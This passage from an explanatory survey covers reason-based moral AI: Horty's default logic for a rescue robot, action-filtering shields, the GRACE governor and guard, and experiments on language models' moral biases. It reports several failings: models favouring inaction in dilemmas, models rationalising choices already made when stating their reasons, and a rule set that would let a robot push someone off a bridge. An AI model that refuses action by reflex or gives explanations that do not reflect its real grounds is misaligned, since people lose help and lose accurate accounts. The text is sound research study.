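| Nobody in danger | ∅ | ∅ | | deliver or wait |
| Someone on the bridge | {pushes} | ∅ | | wait |
| Someone drowning | {leaves} | {leaves} | ∅ | rescue |
| Both | {pushes, leaves} | {leaves} | {pushes} | rescue |

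Horty's format gives the same verdicts, but the weighing relation also ranks the options that the robot should not take. This ranking matters when the drowning person is too far away to save. Waiting and delivering then both leave that person to drown, but delivering also pushes someone else in, so the robot must wait.

The default theory gives a worse answer here. When rescue is impossible, Baum and colleagues' method adds that impossibility to the facts. The rescue rule is still triggered and has priority. To test whether it defeats the waiting rule, we add "rescue" to the facts, which makes them contradictory. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the robot doesn't wait, so the waiting rule is defeated. The only proper scenario is the empty one, and the robot is free to push the person off the bridge and deliver its package. A designer could prevent this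 by requiring that a defeating rule's conclusion be possible, but the published definitions don't require it.

Horty's format also has the advantage that one rule's conclusion can trigger another rule. For example, a scream may support the conclusion that someone is drowning, which supports a rescue. A reasons structure has no such steps, so the modeller must already know which properties each option has. Baum and colleagues don't use this feature of Horty's theory, because their premises are always observed facts and their conclusions are always types of action.

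Default rules also match the way people give reasons. Someone who jumps into a river will explain that a child was drowning, which is the premise of a rule. In Schwarz's terms, this fact shows that an action would promote something that matters, whereas the properties in a reasons structure are usually the things that matter.

A default theory is also easier to build up one case at a time than a general weighing relation. Ten rules have at most 45 pairs to rank, and a designer can ignore a pair until its rules conflict. Ten properties can form 1,024 bundles, so a general weighing relation is much harder to specify unless the designer assumes something simpler, such as additive weights.

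### Filtering actions and learning from a judge

Baum and colleagues add Horty's theory to a reinforcement learner as a shield, a filter that removes some actions before the agent chooses. The robot still learns from rewards how to deliver packages quickly, but it can take only the actions the shield allows.

An obligation such as "rescue" is a type of action that may take many steps. For each obligation φ and each state s, the designer supplies the set T(φ, s) of first steps with which the robot could begin to carry it out. If the robot has picked the proper scenario S*, the shield allows the steps in

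⋂ T(φ, s), taken over every obligation φ that the rules in S* support.

When the robot faces the dilemma with both rules but no priority between them, it may happen to pick the waiting rule. The shield then removes only the step down towards the bridge, which is the one step that would begin the rescue. The robot can still move left, right or up, try to pull someone out of the water, or stay where it is.

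The robot finds the proper scenarios by testing every subset of its rules. Two rules have 4 subsets, but 20 have more than a million, so an agent with a realistic number of rules would need a faster method.

The robot begins with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, who comments only when the robot has done something wrong. The judge states what the robot should have done and why, for example "rescue, because someone was drowning". If the robot has no rule connecting that reason to that action, it adds one. It then gives the rule priority over every rule in the scenario it had picked.

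1. The robot ignores a drowning person. The judge objects, and it learns the rescue rule.
2. The robot pushes someone off the bridge. The judge objects, and it learns the waiting rule.
3. The robot faces the dilemma and picks the waiting rule. The judge objects that it should have rescued the drowning person, so the rescue rule gets priority.

The robot learns the priority only by getting the dilemma wrong. If it picks the rescue rule in the third step, the judge has no complaint and the robot will pick at random again next time. If it picks each rule half the time, there is a 1 in 32 chance that it still hasn't learned the priority after five dilemmas.

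The method depends on consistent feedback. Suppose a second judge sees the rescue and objects that the robot should have waited. Because the judges disagree about which duty is more important, the robot now gives each rule priority over the other. Horty's theory doesn't allow circular priorities, but if the robot applied the definitions anyway, each rule would defeat the other and neither duty would be binding. Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future work.

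A robot can also follow its reasons perfectly and still behave terribly. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. The shield guarantees only internal justification. Before its first correction, a robot has no reasons, so it can pass a drowning person without acting against any. Whether its actions are also externally justified therefore depends on the judge who corrects it.

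### Tests in the bridge world

The 2024 paper describes the design and leaves its evaluation to later work. Dargasz, in a master's thesis supervised by members of the same group, built a working version and called it a reason-based artificial moral agent. The agent also uses Horty's theory, but it treats the duty not to push people off the bridge as a constraint, which a shield can enforce, and the duty to rescue someone as a task, which it learns to perform with a dedicated neural network.

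This division makes sense because a shield works on one step at a time. Blocking every step that would push someone is enough to satisfy a prohibition on pushing people. But a robot could keep taking steps that leave a rescue possible without ever completing one, so a duty to rescue requires some skill at rescuing as well as a shield.

Dargasz reports that the agent learned sound reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred from them. She compared it with a popular alternative that uses separate moral and practical rewards, and considers the results promising for the reason-based agent. The experiments also revealed limitations in the architecture and the implementation.

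The judge in these experiments was a program with fixed rules, so the tests can show only that the agent recovers a set of reasons someone has already written down. That is a necessary first step, but it doesn't show what the agent would learn from people who are unsure, disagree, or give the wrong reason for a correct verdict.

The bridge world also makes it much easier to notice what matters, because every state comes with labels such as "someone is drowning". A real robot would have to work this out from camera images and tell a drowning person from a swimmer. If it confused the two, it could reason flawlessly and still act wrongly. The robot in the 2024 design also doesn't have to learn which steps begin a rescue, a task Baum and colleagues identify as a challenge for future work.

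### Weights instead of priorities

In Horty's theory as Baum and colleagues use it, only a single rule can defeat another, so weaker reasons can't combine to outweigh a stronger one. Suppose the bridge is also icy, which gives the robot a second reason to wait. If the rescue rule has priority over each waiting rule, it defeats them both, and it would defeat any number of such rules. A designer who thinks ice and a person together should outweigh the rescue has to add a rule with both facts in its premise and give it the highest priority.

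Numerical weights handle this case directly. If each reason to wait has a weight of 2 and the reason to rescue has a weight of 3, rescuing wins against one reason to wait but loses to two, which together weigh 4. Numeric default logic assigns such weights to default rules. Benoît Alcaraz, Aleks Knoks and David Streit have proposed estimating the weights of reasons with metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search methods.

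Weights might also be easier to learn. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes numbers in small steps that reduce error. A priority either holds or doesn't, so there is nothing to change gradually. Suppose instead that an agent waits with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r − w)),

where w is the weight for waiting and r the weight for rescuing. With w = 2 and r = 3, it waits 27% of the time. If the judge says it should have rescued, one step of gradient descent, with the step size set to 1, raises r by 0.27 and lowers w by 0.27. The agent now waits 18% of the time. It also learns from cases it gets right, unlike Baum and colleagues' robot.

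But weights bring back part of the problem with rewards. If weights simply add up, enough trivial reasons to wait will eventually outweigh the reason to save a drowning person, just as enough television viewers outweighed Jones. A fixed order of priority prevents that, but it also never lets lesser reasons add up. A general weighing relation over bundles of reasons could let some reasons add up and not others, though someone would have to specify or learn it.

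### GRACE and the therapy assistant

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the same approach to other kinds of agent, including language models. They object to designs that combine practical goals and moral limits in one opaque policy. When such an agent does something wrong, it's hard to find out why, and people affected by the decision can't identify a specific reason or rule to contest. Anyone checking the agent also has to test the whole policy instead of only its moral part.

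GRACE, which stands for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, divides the work among three modules:

- The **moral module** identifies the morally relevant facts and uses Horty's theory to work out which types of action are permissible.
- The **decision-making module** contains the original agent, such as a language model, and proposes the action that best serves its goal within those limits.
- The **guard** checks the proposed action and blocks it if it doesn't belong to a permissible type.

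A moral advisor outside the system acts as the judge. The advisor could be a human overseer, an expert committee or a set of professional norms.

Jahn and colleagues' main example is a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-priority rule to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Because the patient's location is private, the assistant may not disclose it and does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

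Later, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule defeats the privacy rule but is not ranked against the patient's wishes. The moral module permits both of the resulting proper scenarios, one in which the assistant reports the risk and one in which it respects the request.

Baum and colleagues' robot would pick at random between two such scenarios. In GRACE, the decision-making module chooses, and it may take into account how serious the risk is and whether an intervention would work. That seems better than choosing at random, since these facts matter. But then the opaque part of the system makes the hardest moral decision, which the separation was meant to prevent. The guard can't settle the choice, because both actions are permissible. A designer could have the assistant refer unresolved conflicts to a person, but someone at risk may not be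 able to wait for an answer.

Another oddity in the example is that the reporting rule defeats the privacy rule even when the assistant reports nothing. If the assistant decides to respect the patient's request, it therefore has no remaining duty to keep their location private.

What the assistant learns can also depend on irrelevant details of the case. GRACE's update method gives the new rule priority over every rule that was triggered when the assistant went wrong. If the patient's first message had also included "please call me Sam", the rule about following wishes would have been triggered too. Reporting would then have taken priority over all the patient's wishes, and the assistant would have had to report the risk when the patient later asked it not to intervene. The advisor's comment would have been the same. Giving the new rule priority only over rules that conflicted with it at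 the time would avoid this.

Recognising morally relevant facts is harder for a therapy assistant than for a robot that receives labels. Someone at risk may only hint at it, and an apparent threat of self-harm can be a joke or a song lyric. The moral module's rules can be inspected, but the component that turns the conversation into facts is likely to be another neural network. Jahn and colleagues' separation of the two therefore makes it easier to find out whether the reasoning or the reading of the situation was at fault, but it does not make that reading more reliable. The guard faces a similar problem when it has to decide whether an action belongs to a permitted type. It can check whether a telephone number belongs to an emergency service, but checking whether advice respects a patient's wishes is harder.

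Jahn and colleagues cite two prototypes by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They say these show the approach is feasible but report no measurements for either. They plan to test how much performance the agent loses, how reliably it follows its reasons in new situations, and whether real human overseers can correct it. Until those tests are done, the therapy example shows how the rules would interact, but not how often a language model inside GRACE would behave well.

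Even good results on test cases might not settle that. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and they warn that existing tests may not measure what deployment requires. The tests mostly check whether a model agrees with human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. These scenarios usually give the model the morally relevant facts, much as the labels do for the robot on the bridge.

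### Adjusting trust in moral theories

An agent might also be unsure which moral theory to follow. It can then consult several theories and give each a credence, a number that represents how confident it is in the theory or how many people endorse it. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that these credences should depend on the situation. The proposal uses neither Horty's theory nor Dietrich and List's.

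In their example, a small firefighting robot can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. One contains insulin that many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues, and the other contains an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism favours saving the insulin, while a rule to help anyone in immediate danger favours saving the patient. But the robot has little time or computing power, so it can't reliably forecast whether the blockade will continue.

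Szabo and Modgil represent this with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of a theory and an action. The number is low when the context makes the theory's evaluation of that action unreliable. Utilitarianism gets 0.1 for the left room, and every other pair gets 1. In one version of the method, the new credence is the smaller of this number and the original credence, rescaled so that the credences for each action add up to 1. The original credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for the rule-based theory. For the left room, these become 0.1 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right room don't change.

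An action's score is the average of the theories' evaluations of it, weighted by these credences.

| | Utilitarian value | Rule-based value | Score with original credences | Score with adjusted credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Right room | 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The robot goes to the right room, but it would have done so without the adjustment, because the rule-based theory assigns higher stakes to the patient.

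Other features of a situation can count against rules. A rule against vehicles in a park was not written with emergencies in mind, so an ambulance driver should trust it less when someone in the park is injured. This resembles a moral theory in which different properties matter in different contexts. But in Dietrich and List's format, the relevant properties are the same for every option in a context, whereas Szabo and Modgil let the credences differ between options in the same context.

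That difference has a surprising effect. Suppose the robot consults two versions of utilitarianism. The first values the left room at 1 and the right at 0, and the second values them at 4 and 3, so both prefer the left room. The credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The scores are

left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61.

The robot chooses the right room, although every theory it consults ranks the left one higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks higher must be chosen. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can occur with a broad class of methods, and they defend it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted a higher share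 of men than of women overall, although four of its six largest departments admitted a higher share of women. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The second theory gives higher numbers to both rooms, and the right room benefits because that theory counts for more in its score. It's like comparing two essays when a generous examiner has marked most of one and a strict examiner most of the other. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's values, it still rates the left room higher by the same amount, but the scores become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The robot's choice reverses because we moved the scale's starting point, which may have no moral significance.

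A designer could instead account for the forecast's unreliability in the utilitarian evaluation. If the robot doubts that the blockade will last, a utilitarian would already assign a lower expected value to saving the insulin. The credences could then be the same for both rooms, and an option that every theory preferred would always win.

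## Which considerations move language models

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and then from further training on how a chatbot should respond, rather than from a list of moral rules written into it. To find out which properties of a case affect its answers, researchers have to change the case and see whether the answer changes.

### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how 285 Americans and four since-superseded models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) answered 22 problems. On the nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. On the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical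 practices, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

In a second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. The models still favoured inaction. They also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent answer. People's answers were much more stable. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4o as an exception to the tendency to say "no". Both biases also appeared with everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum.

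The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments showed neither. This suggests that chatbot training introduced the biases, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

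*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, built from 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one example, you have promised to repay an old debt to a relative who is now very successful, while you are struggling. In the first version, you haven't started the repayment, and the question is whether to start it. In the second, you have scheduled a bank transfer for tomorrow, and the question is whether to cancel it. The promise and the two possible outcomes are the same, but a model that answers "no" both times breaks the promise in the first version and keeps it in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and answering "yes" both times as action bias. The table shows some of their results.

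| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Newer Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models have since come out. The percentages also overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated advocates of different moral philosophies disagreed. The eight models in their main test gave double "no" answers on an average of 30% of these dilemmas, but on only about 17% of a random sample from the full pool of 657.

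In OMIT, "no" always means doing nothing, so the test can't distinguish a reluctance to act from the bias towards the word "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. A double "no" isn't always a mistake either, since someone who thinks that actively breaking a promise is worse than letting it lapse could give both answers to the debt dilemma. In Dietrich and List's terms, she would care about a relational property, whether an outcome requires her to step in. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related point that removing biases from a model requires deciding which ones it should keep, which is an ethical decision.

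### Changing the words or changing the facts

If a question changes from "Do you approve?" to "Do you oppose?", a model should switch its answer between "yes" and "no" without changing its judgement. If the model is told that someone promised to repay the money, its judgement may reasonably change. An experimenter who varies both the wording and the facts can measure their effects separately.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, provides a way to do this. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports repayment when supporting it means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when it means answering "no". Then

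stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose researchers ask about a loan with and without a promise to repay it, and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| | p₊ | p₋ | Stance | Pull towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Promise | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The promise moves the model from neutral to clearly in favour of repayment, which is a sensible response. The pull of 0.2 comes only from the wording and is the same in both rows.

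Huang applied this method to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. He varied the question, the order of the printed answers and their labels, and ran most of the models with different amounts of reasoning. All 23 resulting configurations had at least one measurable pull.

The models had different biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, had a pull of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the answers. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost neutral, at −0.08. But when Huang labelled the answers A and B, Luna showed a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing. By contrast, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an earlier generation of models leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreeing. A bias found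 in one model is therefore weak evidence about other models.

Reasoning before answering reduced some of these pulls but didn't remove them all. With more reasoning, Luna's pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while its overall score on the yes-or-no test hardly changed.

However, the models seem to have fairly stable judgements, which a single yes-or-no question measures badly. The question format swayed answers most on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and the effect faded where the model clearly favoured one option. When Huang let models answer in their own words, 97.5% of the responses contained a decision that two other models could both identify. Those decisions also correlated well with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was, typically at 0.87.

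### Ratings, decoys and special treats

Shopping experiments can change a product's price or rating and leave everything else alone, which makes it easier to see which properties affect a choice. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) did this with 17 models in over 80,000 trials. A higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of the models. The effect on GPT-4o Mini was about 20 points, which was still more than four times the effect on people. Thirteen models significantly preferred cheaper products. Ratings had little effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, whose choices depended heavily on the order of the products. Most of these models now have successors.

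There is some evidence of an attraction effect in language models. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that Itzhak and colleagues found one in models trained to follow instructions. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports something similar in simulated travellers whose route choices a language model guided. In two settings, no more than 2% of travellers took a newly added road, but its presence shifted others towards the existing road that was clearly better. The study measured this shift against a standard traffic model fitted to the travellers' choices before the new road was added.

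A language model may show this pattern because it compares the options and treats dominance as a reason to choose one of them, as Simonson's students did, or because it reproduces a human tendency that is common in its training text. The shares of travellers on each road fit both explanations.

The results on framing are mixed. In auction experiments with four families of models, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) described the same payoffs either as possible gains or as possible losses from an initial sum. The results were noisy, and most framings made the models bid worse than the plain description did. The models were sensitive to wording, but they didn't show the clear reversal that Tversky and Kahneman found with the disease problem.

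Cues about the purpose of a purchase had clearer effects. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model chose a premium product more often when cues suggested that the purchase was for pleasure rather than for practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one more than tripled the premium share. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36%.

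Wanting a treat is a good reason to buy something nicer, so a model that ignored it would give worse advice. But a gift card that works in any department of a shop is as good as cash there, so it gives the buyer little reason to spend more. The experiment measures the effects of both cues in the same way, so it can't show which effect is a mistake.

### Varying one moral feature at a time

Researchers have used the same approach to estimate how much each moral consideration counts. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas vary in nine ways, including whether those at risk are people or pets, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally.

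The measure for each feature is its average marginal component effect, which is

P(spares the group, given the feature) − P(spares the group, without it),

averaged over all the other features. If a model spares the larger group 80% of the time and the smaller group 20% of the time, group size has an effect of 0.6.

A reason's average effect can hide how that effect depends on other reasons. Suppose crossing legally raises a group's chance of being spared by 0.4 when the group is made up of adults and lowers it by 0.4 when the group is made up of children. If adult and child groups are equally common, the average effect is 0, although legality matters in every case. The experimenter would have to estimate the effect separately for adults and children to detect this.

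Oh and Demberg (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers, and concluded that earlier findings about those answers don't hold up. Randomly swapping the order and the labels would stop a preference for "Case 2" from looking like a preference for pedestrians, but it can't recover judgements that were never reflected in the model's answers. A model that always picked "Case 2" would get an effect of 0 for all nine features, as if it gave them no weight.

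Another check is to add irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses a story about a nurse who wants to replace her family's system of caring for elderly relatives with a paid agency. One version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass. The model has to identify the morally relevant features, which should include the unpaid work that the old system puts on the women of the family but not the added sounds.

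The way a case is presented can also reduce the influence of features that should count. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied whether an action involved an intention to harm or a benefit to the agent. These features influenced models' choices less when the case appeared as an image than when it appeared as text.

A model can notice a morally relevant feature without giving it the right weight. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), people compared answers that models and other people gave about 12 moral stories. The models were about as good as people at connecting features with reasons, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now superseded, were significantly worse at judging the features' relative importance. Because human raters set the standard, this result shows that the two models departed from common opinion, which may not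 be a moral error.

### A test of helping at a rising cost

Before most of this work on language models, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, proposed a way to test an agent's motive from its behaviour. Someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date will probably stop when the date leaves, whereas someone who wants to help will put up with more inconvenience. They suggested that one agent acts more morally than another if two things are true:

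1. Its moral behaviour is less sensitive to rising costs.
2. Its morally neutral behaviour still adapts to costs in the normal way.

The second condition excludes agents that just keep doing whatever they were doing.

Mao and colleagues tried the test on small reinforcement learners in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could reach all the fruit, while a short agent needed help to get the only kind it could digest. The researchers made helping a bigger sacrifice by widening the desert between the two kinds of fruit, since the tall agent couldn't eat while crossing it.

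They trained three tall agents with the reward

r′ = r − β × max(lead, 0),

where r is the reward from eating and "lead" is how far the tall agent's recent rewards exceed the short one's. The values of β were 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With a lead of 4, the first agent loses 3 points and the third loses only 1. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest β kept helping the most, and the one with the lowest stopped helping altogether.

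Mao and colleagues cautioned that they could not yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition, because they had tested only the first condition. They thought the tall agents would probably behave the same way if the short agent were removed, which would mean the tall agents were merely inflexible.

Even an agent that met both conditions might be acting only on a strong incentive. A delivery robot with a large enough penalty for pushing people off a bridge would also accept serious drawbacks to avoid doing so, and would still adapt to drawbacks elsewhere. The test can show how much weight an agent gives a consideration, but not whether the agent treats it as moral.

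### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

We can ask a language model to explain its verdict, but the explanation may leave out something that influenced it. For example, if swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict, an explanation that mentions only the people affected is incomplete.

Paired dilemmas can help check whether a model's stated reason affected its answers. Lee and colleagues repeated their test after telling the eight models to think step by step before answering. In one dilemma, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients. Llama-3.1-70B had originally answered "no" both when asked whether to report the colleague and when asked whether to withdraw a report. With step-by-step reasoning, it cited the patients' need for the medicine in both versions and gave answers that kept the supply going. The stated reason fits both answers, as we would expect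 if it had affected them.

The stated reasons often fit less well. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had originally answered "no" to both versions, and searched the new reasoning for references to ethical theories, duties or principles.

| New answers | Cases | Reasoning that mentioned a principle |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome both times | 270 | 61% |
| "No" to both | 174 | 45% |
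| "Yes" to both | 73 | 62% |

These figures imply that about 287 cases mentioned a principle. In about 43% of those, the model's two answers favoured opposite outcomes, compared with about 54% of the cases that didn't mention one. Citing a principle therefore goes with somewhat more consistency. When the two answers favoured opposite outcomes, a principle about the outcome, such as protecting patients, can't have decided both. But the count doesn't show what each principle was, and a principle against interfering would support answering "no" both times.

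The order of reasoning and answering also affected the results. When the models reasoned first, the average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, though double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. When the models gave a tentative answer, stated the best case against it, and answered again, the rate of double "no" answers rose to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already chosen inaction may use its later reasoning to rationalise that choice.

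*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that GPT and Gemini models stated with their choices in particular contexts. Both departed from their principles, and in one group of questions Gemini's departure was about twice as large as GPT's. The stated principles may still have been sincere and have influenced the models' choices. The professor who generally favours a reform but votes against it after a breach of procedure also departs from a general preference for a reason.

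A stricter test would remove the stated reason and leave everything else the same. A model whose answer depended on the poor patients' need should become more likely to report the colleague if those patients could get their medicine legally elsewhere. If its answer didn't change, its explanation would be hard to believe. Consistent answers to the original pair can't show that the stated reason affected the choice, because a model might protect the supply for some other reason and mention the patients because that is what people usually write.

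### Does a language model have reasons at all?

All these experiments treat some properties of a case as reasons for the model's answer. Graff (2026), in *Decision-makers without Reasons*, argues that calling them reasons is misleading. Graff holds that moral reasons apply only to those who share in the human "form of life", a phrase from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and that AI systems do not share in it now and will not in the foreseeable future. Graff also argues that none of the main accounts of motivating reasons lets us attribute such reasons to AI systems.

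Graff's criticism extends to recent proposals to explain AI systems' outputs to users by giving the systems' own reasons. If a doctor hears that a system recommended surgery "because the patient is in pain", she may assume that the system understands why pain matters and would reconsider if surgery made the pain worse. If the system has only learned that certain words in a patient's notes go with surgery, the explanation will mislead her.

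The best reply extends Dietrich and List's functionalism about preferences to reasons, so that something counts as a motivating reason because of the role it plays. If adding a promise reliably changes a model's recommendation, whatever the wording, and can be outweighed by a more serious consideration, then the promise plays the role that a reason plays in a person. The functionalist can add that wording also affects people, who still have reasons, so the biases Cheung and colleagues found don't show that models lack reasons.

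But a property can influence a choice without being a reason for it, as the default did for the employee in the insurance scheme. The order of the answers influences a model in much the same way. A functionalist therefore has to explain how a promise differs from the order of the answers. One proposal is that a model can use the promise in reasoning about new cases and weigh it against other considerations, whereas the order changes the model's choice only when it is nearly undecided. Huang's results give this some support. Graff could accept all of this and still deny that the promise is the model's reason, because on Graff's view even a perfect imitation of moral reasoning wouldn't make a system a participant in human life.

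Mao and colleagues avoid the dispute by assessing only behaviour, which they think can be useful even if AI systems have nothing corresponding to human intentions. Graff partly agrees, allowing that a system could be "functionally moral", meaning that it responds to morally relevant features without having moral reasons. Graff thinks this may be feasible in limited domains but doubts that AI systems can do it reliably across a wide range of situations, because nobody can fully write down the skill of noticing what matters. Graff's thesis also develops numeric default logic, the weighted version of Horty's theory, to help build such systems.
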